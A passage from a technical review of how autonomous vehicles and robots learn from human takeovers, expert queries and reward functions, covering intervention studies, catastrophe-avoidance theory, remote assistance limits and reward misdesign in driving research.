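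The models then ran in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. The deployed model completed 70.87% of them without a fault. Copying the drivers directly raised this to 75.30%, and training on the improved targets raised it to 81.60%. Direct copying helped most with left turns across traffic, where success rose from 42.55% to 63.83%, but it slightly reduced success when other cars cut in, from 86.94% to 84.90%. Replacing the recorded path more freely did worse than replacing it selectively.

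The human corrections were therefore valuable even though many were imperfect. However, the improved targets are less independent than the original ones because a model chose them and some were variations on the deployed model's own plans. In the simulated tests, surrounding traffic followed its recorded course whatever the car did, so the results do not show how other drivers would respond to earlier manoeuvres.

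### How often the person is right

Experts may correct a system too late, and they may also choose poor actions. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Q-OIL* by asking eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The supervisors watched the arm through two camera views and could take over with a hand controller. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate reference model for each task, which estimated how quickly the arm could finish after any given action.

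People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than because of a single bad move. Measured one at a time, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its actions elsewhere. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 60.6% of takeovers, while a rule based on single bad actions caught 44.9%. However, only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress rule were takeovers. A developer who labels the last action before a takeover as the mistake will therefore often label the wrong action.

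The corrections were only moderately reliable. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where a random choice between the two would score 50%. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from completing the task than when the person took over. People also did worse in takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. On average, their actions implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations.

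These figures depend on the reference model, which scores movements only by how quickly they reach the goal. A cautious movement can score badly, as can a sound strategy that differs from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The hand controller may also have made people clumsier. Pressing a brake pedal is simpler than guiding a gripper, so the percentages may not apply to driving. They do show that corrections from people experienced with a machine are not always good labels.

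How much this matters depends on the learning method. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used simulated experts that always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods. When four people supervised instead, HG-DAgger learned something but did worse than Q-OIL, which rewards the robot for exploring near the human's actions without requiring exact copying.

A correction can also define a range of acceptable actions. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) centres the range on the person's action and sets its width according to how far that action was from the robot's. Suppose a robot steers at 0 degrees, the person corrects it to 10, and the designer extends the range by half the difference on each side. Training accepts 5 to 15 degrees. If the person later corrects 16 degrees to 12 in the same situation, the new range is 10 to 14, and the overlap between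 the two ranges is also 10 to 14. The method improved robot performance across several handling tasks, most of all when the corrections were noisy. It assumes that the range contains a good action, so it cannot compensate for a correction in the wrong direction.

### Keeping track of who acted

A log of supervised operation mixes the person's actions with the machine's. Training on all of it as expert data uses the model's own habits as labels, while keeping only the human takeovers discards most of the recording. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that uses both kinds of action. It labels each stretch of 50 actions as human or machine and leaves out stretches that contain both. The label does not measure how well the person or machine acted. The model receives the label as an extra input during training. When the robot later works alone, the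 software sets that input to "human", which steers the model towards the kind of action that people took.

In a test of TIDE, a real two-armed robot had to insert a screwdriver bit, fold a towel, hang a towel and pack a chain into a box. A person supervised each training session and took over when necessary, while eight data-centre processors updated the model. The robot received new versions between attempts, and each session took less than an hour. The robot then attempted each task 20 times without help. On all four tasks, the final model got further than both the starting model and a model trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations.

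TIDE performed about as well as a more conventional schedule, in which the researchers kept the model fixed during the session, collected takeovers for the same length of time and trained it only afterwards. TIDE completed the bit task equally often, each towel task one more time in 20 attempts and the chain task two more times. The takeover data therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, and updating during the session mainly produced it sooner. Getting the improvement sooner is less useful for a car whose developer has to test every new version.

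Marking who acted improved results on the bit task, the only task on which the researchers tested it. The person controlled the robot for just 3.69% of the 21.6 minutes of recorded operation, or about 48 seconds. TIDE's robot then completed 80.0% of the task's stages, compared with 67.5% when training used only the human stretches of the session and 65.0% when it used the whole session without marks. With 20 attempts of two stages each, these gaps amount to five and six stages.

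TIDE makes the absence of a correction more informative by also checking the outcome. It adds the machine's actions to the training data only if the supervisor confirms that the whole attempt succeeded. This filter removes many bad examples, but it also discards every failed attempt, and in a safety-critical system those may be the most important to study.

The share of time under human control fell during the bit session, the only one for which Gu and colleagues show this trend. They caution that this share does not measure how well the robot works alone, and that learning may not be the only cause of the decline. A supervisor could also become more tolerant as the session goes on. Fewer takeovers also mean fewer new labels. Kelly and colleagues had already seen this in their last round of training, which yielded fewer expert labels than planned because the model rarely needed the expert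 to intervene.

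## When the system has to ask an expert

A safety driver can take over only after noticing the danger. Alternatively, the system can detect when it needs help and ask an expert. The expert then has less to watch, and each answer labels a situation that was difficult for the model. There is also a mathematical argument that, when mistakes are irreversible, no system can learn safely without outside help.

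### Why trial and error is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this argument for learning systems in general, with robotic vehicles among their examples. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, which includes a single crash. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Without outside help, a system finds out what an action leads to only by taking it.
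2. Some outcomes are permanent. Years of good driving do not reverse a fatal crash.
3. The outcome does not reveal the risk. If overtaking on a blind bend has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a head-on collision, 999 of every 1,000 attempts go into the log as successes.
4. An action that the system has never tried may be the best one available or a fatal one, and nothing in its own data shows which.

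*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, illustrates the last premise with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A system must make an irreversible choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. No method of choosing can guarantee a good result, because swapping the two outcomes would change nothing the system can observe beforehand.

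The premises do not hold everywhere. In a simulator a crash does no damage, because the developer can restart the run. Developers may also know that certain actions are unsafe and forbid them, and a near miss can reveal some of the risk without the harm. Plaut and colleagues accept that a system may detect some near misses, but they expect any sufficiently general system to meet new situations after deployment. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that information about fatal actions has to come from outside the system's own trials, but not that a person must always be on call. An expert can supply that information for situations that nobody simulated or foresaw.

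Stopping is often a safe default for road vehicles. In those cases, a car can stop without asking an expert and needs one only to get moving again. But stopping on a level crossing or in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the argument applies in full there.

### How a good average hides a disaster

Most theory of online learning judges a system by its average loss per step, which can be very low even when disaster is likely. Suppose a vehicle makes a million decisions, of which 1,000 are in unfamiliar situations and carry a 0.1% risk of disaster each, while the rest carry none. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, or one in a million per decision. The chance of getting through all 1,000 unfamiliar situations without disaster is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

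The average loss can fall even as survival becomes less likely. Over 100 million decisions, including 10,000 in unfamiliar situations, the average loss falls to one in ten million, but the chance of survival drops to about 1 in 22,000.

Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding them. Let μₜ be that chance at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps without one is then μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The system's regret is the difference between this product and the one that the expert would achieve in the same situations. As T grows, a good method has to bring both the total regret and the share of steps at which it asks for help towards zero.

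If the vehicle in the example asks an expert in all 1,000 unfamiliar situations, it asks at 0.1% of its decisions, or once every 17 minutes on average at one decision a second. The expert's error rate limits how much this improves the chance of survival. If each of the expert's choices carries a 0.001% risk, the chance rises from 37% to 99%. With a less careful expert, at 0.01% risk per choice, it rises to about 90%.

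### The worst case

The example assumes that the vehicle can tell which 1,000 situations are unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues prove that no method can do well in every possible environment while asking the expert on a shrinking share of steps. In the worst case, such a method's regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, meaning the system almost certainly fails to survive where the expert almost certainly would have.

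The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the expert's answer in one section doesn't help in the others. A system that can ask far fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them, and about half its guesses are wrong.

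A single wrong guess does little harm, because the proof allows danger to build up only gradually from one situation to the next, and a short section limits how far it can build up. But the harm from many wrong guesses adds up. In a run with a million steps, 1,000 questions and 30,000 sections, where danger builds up at the fastest rate the proof considers, an average wrong guess carries a risk of 1 in 120,000. The system makes about 480,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about 2%, while the expert, who always picks the safe action, is certain to survive.

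Roads are more regular than this, and a driver who learns to brake for one lorry has learned something about the next, so the theorem does not show that a self-driving car must ask constantly. It does mean that a developer who promises safety with few questions is relying on an assumption about the environment, and has to state and defend it.

### When rare questions are enough

The positive result in the same paper needs two assumptions. One is that similar situations call for similar actions. Suppose the system is in situation x and reuses an action the expert chose in situation x′. Compared with the expert's choice for x, this lowers safety by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the action lowers safety by at most 0.2 percentage points.

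The other assumption is that the expert decides by a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the family "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres" has one rule for each value of d. For a single obstacle, some values of d make the car brake and others let it drive on. For two obstacles, no value of d makes it brake for the farther one and drive on for the nearer, so the VC dimension is 1. In the worst-case proof, the dimension grows with the number of sections. The result for families with a finite VC dimension also requires that situations do not cluster too tightly. This requirement can be dropped if the family is simple by a stricter measure.

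Under these assumptions, the following method works:

1. The software keeps a set of candidate rules, each with a weight.
2. At random moments it asks the expert, then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
3. At other moments it picks a candidate, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
4. It searches for the most similar earlier situation in which the expert gave that same action. If that situation is close enough, the system acts. Otherwise it asks and stores the answer.

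The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues show that the total regret and the share of steps on which the system asks a question both approach zero.

The upper limit on the share of steps where the system asks a question falls slowly as the number of steps, T, grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the system asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With one dimension and a million steps, that is 100,000 questions, or 10% of steps. With ten dimensions it is about 72% of steps, and bringing the share down to 1% would take 10⁸⁴ steps. Describing a street scene takes many more than ten dimensions. A real system might need far fewer questions than these upper limits, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

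The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so a system that matches a reckless expert is reckless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no expert in it is nearly always safe.

The 2025 paper removes two limits of the earlier one, which dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and compared the system with the expert on the same sequence of situations. A car that never moves avoids most catastrophes but is useless, and in driving each action helps determine the next situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that a system can avoid catastrophe and earn nearly as much reward per step as the expert while asking for help less and less often, even in an environment with infinitely many possible situations and no restarts. They start from a method that learns from the correct answer at every step, adapt it to learn from occasional answers, and add the similarity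 test to make it avoid catastrophe. They also show that any method with a general guarantee against catastrophe, in their sense, earns high reward. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so a system with enough time could ask about every one. The new bound on questions is also lower, at about 53% of steps for ten dimensions and a million steps.

Both papers rely on a measure of similarity that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The system needs to recognise an unfamiliar situation, which Plaut and colleagues call "far from trivial", but it does not need a complete description of what makes situations similar.

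### Rules that engineers use

A practical rule for asking an expert turns a measurement into a yes-or-no decision. Novelty rules measure how far the current situation is from the training data, as in the similarity test above. Risk rules forecast what will happen next and check whether the predicted outcome is bad. Disagreement rules check whether several models would act differently.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give a disagreement rule with a mathematical guarantee. The software computes the margin, the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers. It then works out how much the scores could differ under any other model that fits the expert's past answers about equally well. It asks the expert if the margin is small compared with that possible difference. The guarantee allows for an expert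 who sometimes answers wrongly, but its limit on the number of questions rises with the number of situations in which the expert is nearly undecided. Asking about a truly ambiguous object takes up the expert's time and may produce an answer little better than chance.

SAGE (self-aware guided exploration) combines predicted risk with novelty. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a group of models to forecast the next few moments. Their risk score, called "fear", is a weighted average of the predicted probability of a safety violation and the models' uncertainty about their forecast. When the score passes a threshold, the expert takes over for a short period to avoid switching rapidly between the expert and the system.

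The software compares each forecast with what then happened and lowers the threshold when recent errors are larger, so an expert steps in sooner where forecasts have been poor. For example, if the two parts of the score have equal weight, a predicted risk of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a score of 0.4. The car might carry on where accurate forecasts have kept the threshold at 0.5, but the expert would take over on an unfamiliar road where poor forecasts have lowered it to 0.3. The system then trains on the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better than its own.

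| Test of SAGE | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated driving, switched to a new route after 1,000 practice runs | Success fell less than with two methods that had no expert, and recovered faster |
| Scenes from Waymo's driving logs, with other vehicles made more dangerous (100 test scenes) | 13.2% of runs ended in a collision, against 43.8% for standard reinforcement learning and 29.0% for a method that predicts danger but has no expert |
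| Simulated pedestrian stepping out from in front of a parked truck | Time to collision rose in later training, while standard reinforcement learning kept colliding |
| Real ground vehicle in four indoor layouts, 20 runs each | 80 of 80 runs reached the goal, against 70 of 80 for HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over |

In the first two tests, the expert was a separately trained driving model, and in the new-route test it had already learned the route. The third test used a model trained on human demonstrations and corrections. These experts weren't subject to human fatigue or distraction, so the tests show how much a good answer helps when it arrives immediately. The driving tests also compared a system that had an expert with systems that had none, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from asking at the right moments.

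The ground vehicle test is the most direct evidence about physical machines, but the vehicle moved at less than half a metre per second. Eighty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%. In one layout, the vehicle improved on its expert by learning to pass behind an obstacle that crossed its path, where the expert had stopped abruptly.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) checks whether a robot's planned movements resemble those that worked before in similar-looking scenes. Tang and Zhi built it for a two-armed robot that plans 100 small movements at a time. The software stores images and movements from successful runs. Several times a second, it searches these runs for scenes like the current one and compares the planned movements with those that followed in the stored runs. If the scene matches poorly or the movements differ too much in two checks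 in a row, a human operator gets control. The robot takes over again once its plans match successful runs under a stricter test.

Tang and Zhi take the cut-offs from six expert demonstrations that the robot never trained on. They set each cut-off for handing over to the operator so that about 5% of the scores from those demonstrations would fail it. The developer doesn't have to choose a number by hand, but what counts as "normal" depends on six recordings.

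The main test used seven tasks, including folding a towel, packing a box with a lid and sorting wooden plants. The starting model, trained on 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 30.9% of attempts. After two rounds of requests, corrections and retraining with AutoIntervene, it succeeded in 80.0%. Ten extra full demonstrations per task raised success only to 56.0% and took an average of 466 seconds to record, compared with 123 seconds of operator control for AutoIntervene. When people chose when to take over, success reached 68.6% with 180 seconds of control, although they did slightly better than AutoIntervene on two tasks.

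The saving is in recording time only. An operator has to be ready for the whole run, but the 123 seconds don't include the minutes when the robot works alone.

Tang and Zhi also compared their rule, AutoIntervene, with two earlier ones by moving the box five centimetres before the robot reached for its lid. AutoIntervene handed over control every time the box was moved and never in ten ordinary runs. A novelty rule caught 80% of the failures but also interrupted nine of the ten ordinary runs. A rule based on disagreement between the robot and the operator caught 40% and interrupted eight. The comparison used one task with 20 runs per rule, and a request counted as timely up to three seconds after the robot had missed its grasp. A robot can try again after missing a box lid, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 42 metres in three seconds, slightly more than the distance to the grey object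 at dusk.

### When the model is sure and wrong

Suppose the grey object is a rock, but the model gives "bag" a probability of 93%. If the system asks an expert only when confidence is below 90%, it won't ask about this object. The more elaborate rules may also fail to trigger a question, because most of them depend on the same images and training data that led to the mistake.

A novelty rule looks for similar situations in memory. If the car has met grey, crumpled bags before, and an expert drove over them, the closest match to the rock will be a bag, at a small distance. As in the X-ray problem, the two look alike but differ greatly in danger, so the theorem's assumption fails and its guarantee no longer holds. A rule like AutoIntervene's would find a good visual match and a planned action, driving on, that agrees with earlier successful runs.

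A risk score like SAGE's depends on the forecast. If all its models learned from the same drives, they will probably all predict a harmless bump, so both the predicted risk and the uncertainty will be low. The adaptive threshold makes this slightly worse because it responds to recent forecasting errors. There have been few on an ordinary suburban road, so the threshold is near its most permissive setting when the rock appears. Hu and colleagues warn that the score may be wrong in highly atypical scenes and that requests may then come late.

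Disagreement between models is a better signal for asking an expert if the models are likely to make different mistakes. A second model that uses laser range measurements instead of camera images might detect a solid object 20 centimetres high that the camera model missed, and the disagreement would trigger a request to the expert. Ten copies of the camera model trained from different starting points would add much less.

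Random questions are the only part of the theoretical method that does not depend on the models being unsure. If a fleet asked an expert about a random one in every 1,000 objects that its models were sure of, and the models were sure that 10,000 rocks were bags, the expert would label about ten of them as rocks. Those labels could correct the next version of the model, but they would come too late for nearly all the cars that had already hit one of the rocks.

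### The limits of the expert

Even a well-timed request may leave too little time for an answer. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car reaches the object in 2.9 seconds. It needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so it has to start braking within 1.9 seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, gives Waymo's one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Sending a question and receiving the answer would therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, leaving the person about a second and a half to look at a scene for the first time, judge it and respond. At the worst-case delay that May Mobility reported, 500 milliseconds each way, the person would have less than a second.

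Companies therefore design their vehicles to reach safety before asking for help. In its letter to the senator, Aurora (2026) wrote that its driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers a request. Motional's letter describes a car that stops, sends its proposed plan and waits for a person to approve it or suggest another. This works for blocked lanes and confusing roadworks, but not when the car misclassifies a rock as a bag, because it then has no reason to stop.

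One person also covers many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is out at once. The vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If a typical request took a minute, 70 agents working nonstop could answer at most one request for every six miles or so driven. Vehicles probably receive help far less often than that, but none of the seven companies would tell the senator's office the actual rate.

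Averages also understate the problem, because distribution shift tends to affect many vehicles at once. If sudden snow made a tenth of that fleet ask for help in the same minute, 70 people would receive 300 requests. The theorems assume an expert who answers every question immediately, but real experts are hardest to reach when conditions have changed for everyone.

Staff attention is also limited, and the companies manage it very differently. Aurora assigns its remote staff 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's letter describes shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gives evidence that its staff stay equally accurate throughout a shift, and there are no federal standards for this work.

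Software can take over some of the expert's job. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) gave a learning robot arm two automatic helpers. One guides the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other carries out programmed movements based on where the objects appear to be. A scheduler learns when to use each one, and regularly withholds both to check what the arm can do alone. Compared with a method that relies on a person's corrections, this reduced human intervention from 54.03% to 0.77% across five tasks and raised success from 83.67% to 89.67%. A person still had to be there as a final safeguard. The helpers also cover only the failures that their designers anticipated, where an expert is least necessary.

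Finally, the expert can be wrong about a simple question. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car, which had behaved correctly until then, drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. The following month, Waymo told the senator's office that its driving system can reject a suggestion from remote staff, but the system had not done so in Austin.

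An answer like that can do further harm if it becomes a label. Motional explains that plans reviewed by its remote staff can become "high-confidence training data", meant to reduce the need for remote help. It also reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance, though the falling share does not show how much the number of such requests fell. A developer who stored the Austin answer in the same way would train the next model on a picture of a school bus with flashing lights, labelled "no active signals" and recorded as an expert's judgement.

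## Reward functions in place of labels

Expert answers cost money, take time and, as in Austin, are sometimes wrong. A reward function can score everything a machine does without asking anyone. But someone has to write or train the function, and a mistake in it can distort thousands of scores, whereas an expert's wrong answer spoils one label.

### A score for the action taken

A label gives the correct action, whereas a reward R(s, a, s′) scores the action the machine took. Suppose a car approaching a grey object at dusk can drive on, brake or steer round it. Training on the label "brake" makes braking more likely and both alternatives less likely. A reward of −1 for driving on lowers the estimated value of that action but doesn't show which of the other two is better. A reward of +1 for braking doesn't show that braking is best, because steering might have earned +2. Rewards have the advantage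 of not limiting the model to what an expert would have done.

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole trip to get the return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return as G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where τ is the trip and t counts its steps. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], where E is the average over the trips the policy would produce. Because J is an average, a policy with many quick trips and a rare crash can score higher than one with slower trips and no crashes.

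### How a late penalty reaches an earlier decision

If a car hits a rock three seconds after the rock came into view, and its software makes ten decisions a second, thirty decisions precede the penalty. Many methods handle the delay by learning a value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used the standard rule, a form of the Bellman equation:

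Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the policy would choose there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the penalty for hitting the rock is 100 points and γ is 0.9, the setting that Kendall and colleagues used. Training first moves the value of the last decision before impact towards −100. The value of the decision before that moves towards 0.9 × −100 = −90, the one before it towards −81, and so on. After enough passes over the stored data, driving on has a negative value from the moment the object appears, although the car received no penalty then.

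The discount factor determines how much of the penalty reaches that moment. The first of the thirty decisions has a value of −4.7 when γ is 0.9 and about −75 when γ is 0.99. A low discount factor can therefore make a crash three seconds away count for less than a small gain now.

The values also have to show which decision mattered. In the last half-second before impact, the vehicle will crash whether it brakes or drives on, so the two actions have similar values. Two seconds before impact, braking still prevents the collision, so its value is much higher than that of driving on. A learner can calculate this difference only if its data contain both actions or it can generalise from similar situations.

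### The price of a crash

Any penalty for crashing determines how much crash risk the best policy will accept in exchange for other rewards. Suppose a faster trip earns 1 extra point and a crash loses 1,000. Driving faster raises the expected return whenever 1 is greater than 1,000 × p, where p is the added risk of a crash. The best policy under this reward therefore accepts any added risk below one crash in 1,000 trips. In a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, that allows almost ten extra crashes a day. The one-in-1,000 limit is implicit in the ratio of the two weights, which a designer may have chosen separately.

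A much larger penalty lowers the risk the system accepts but can stop the learning. A policy early in training crashes so often that its best option is to stay parked, so it gains no driving experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

A safety-cost limit removes the exchange rate between crashes and reward. The designer leaves crashes out of the reward, counts them separately as costs and limits the expected cost. Haroon and Fleming (2026) describe the standard form in *Certified Safety Curation*: maximise a policy's expected reward J_r(π), subject to its expected cost J_c(π) being at most b. If each crash has a cost of 1 and b is one in a million per trip, the limit rules out a policy that averages two crashes per million trips, however much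 time it saves.

A common way to train under such a limit is to maximise J_r − λ(J_c − b), where J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost and b is the cost budget. The training software raises λ while costs exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. The crash penalty then follows from a stated safety target, which an engineer can read and dispute.

The limit applies to an average, however, so a policy can satisfy it by driving very safely on 99 routes and dangerously on the hundredth. The limit also covers only the events the designer chooses to count, so if those are only collisions, near misses don't count towards it.

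### Hand-written rewards for driving

Kendall and colleagues trained a real car with a very simple reward. The car, a small electric Renault Twizy with a single camera, drove along a 250-metre stretch of private road at up to 10 kilometres an hour. It earned reward for forward speed, and each run ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward corresponded to the distance driven before a takeover. Nobody supplied a correct steering angle, and all the training ran on the car's own computer.

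| Policy | Training on the road | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | 0 | No takeover |

These are the best results for each method, and the researchers had tuned the settings in a simulator beforehand. Even so, the experiment showed that a car could learn to follow a lane from a reward signal, without labels giving the correct actions.

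Besides taking over, the safety driver marked runs for removal when they ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. The software then restored the model to its state before the run. Without this step, the car would have lost reward even when it drove well. The problem would be larger on public roads, where navigation accounted for more than a third of the takeovers in the Chinese logs that *Improving While Deployed* used.

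Kendall and colleagues point out that a car can raise this reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic. They also expect the signal to weaken as the car improves. A car that needs help only once every 10,000 kilometres is rarely penalised. The score also depends on how readily the driver intervenes. Knox and colleagues note that a driver who intervenes readily can shorten the distance between takeovers while lengthening the distance between collisions. The same car would score better but be more dangerous with a more tolerant driver.

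#### Would the car be better off parked?

Knox and colleagues tested whether published driving rewards agree with ordinary judgement. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the return of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash the higher return.

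Designers can easily make the mistake of writing a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, it ends with 400 points if it crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route and none if it stays parked.

The other test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for completing a one-kilometre trip, −1,000 for crashing halfway and 0 for parking. Ten successful trips balance one crash. The car covers 10.5 kilometres in those eleven trips, so any policy that drives further than that between crashes scores higher than staying parked.

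None of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined required driving as safe as that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, driving scored better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. The human figure is a rough estimate, and one of the functions was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by road standards. The survey shows that specialists could publish a reward function without noticing what it allowed. It covers research published by 2021, so it is not evidence about the rewards that companies use in vehicles today.

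#### Hints that become goals

Designers often reward behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some functions rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one paper, the researchers reported that their car failed to take the best line through bends, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

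All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This can catch obvious loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress, but it can't show what the reward encourages in situations the team never tried.

Designers use shaping because a reward that arrives only at the end of a trip gives an untrained driving policy almost nothing to learn from. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) compared policies trained with frequent, detailed rewards and with sparse rewards on simulated routes they had not seen in training. The policy reached its goal without a collision in 40.3% of runs with detailed rewards and 1.2% with sparse ones. The best result, 49.5%, came from using the detailed rewards only to train a teacher model of how the driving environment changes, then training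 the policy on the sparse reward with the teacher's help. This kept the detailed rewards out of the policy's own objective. Even that policy had 9.7 collisions per kilometre, so the results compare speed of learning and do not show that any of the policies is ready for the road.

Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a designer can add reward in proportion to how much closer each step brings a car to its destination, and subtract it at the same rate when the car moves away. If the car drives in a circle, its gains and losses cancel. Knox and colleagues recommend such methods and advise designers to write the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions. None of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely had separated the two.

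### Takeovers as penalties

A takeover can also serve as a reward signal without ending the run. *RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from when the expert decides to intervene. Lin and colleagues explain that the method assigns a negative reward at the start of each intervention and doesn't assume that the expert's corrections are near-optimal.

A penalty at the moment of takeover also lowers the value of the decisions that led up to it, because the Bellman equation passes the penalty backwards. This suits the supervisors whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied, who tended to respond to stalled progress rather than to a single bad move. However, driving without a takeover then counts as acceptable, even if the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

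*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines penalties for takeovers with penalties for safety violations. Its method also trains more often on the moments around takeovers, which partly offsets the rarity of takeovers.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm using both a reward and human interventions. The arm receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Each intervention is treated as a comparison between two actions, and training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the one the robot had proposed.

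The strength of this push depends on whether the person's action still appears better than the robot's current choice. The software converts the difference between their estimated values to a number between 0 and 1. The target strength is 0.88 if the person's action is worth 2 points more, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.12 if the robot's action is worth 2 points more. Old corrections can therefore have largely lost their effect once the robot has learned to choose better actions than the person did.

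In one task, the arm had to press a bell. The reward for success was the same however the arm reached the bell, and a policy trained without the preferences often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. The human corrections favoured an approach from above. Across three tasks on a real arm, Mo and colleagues report faster learning and much less human effort than with earlier methods. The weighting still relies on the robot's own value estimates. If the success reward leaves out a danger, those estimates can reduce the influence of the corrections that would have accounted for it.

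### Judges trained on examples

Some outcomes, such as a folded towel or a considerate merge, are hard to define with a formula. Developers can instead train a model to recognise good results and use its output as the reward.

Mo and colleagues used a success detector, a small image classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the arm has finished. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared such a detector with models that graded progress, either on a five-level scale or continuously. In three simulated tasks, robots learned nearly as well from the graded models as from the simulator's true reward, but significantly worse from the learned yes-or-no detector. The true reward was also a yes-or-no signal, so the weakness lay in learning to detect success from video rather than in the yes-or-no format.

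A preference model learns from comparisons, which people often find easier than giving scores. It assigns each recording a value V and estimates the probability that recording A is better than recording B as 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B))). A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the values, so adding 10 to every value would not change it. A preference model can therefore rank two drives without showing whether either was safe enough.

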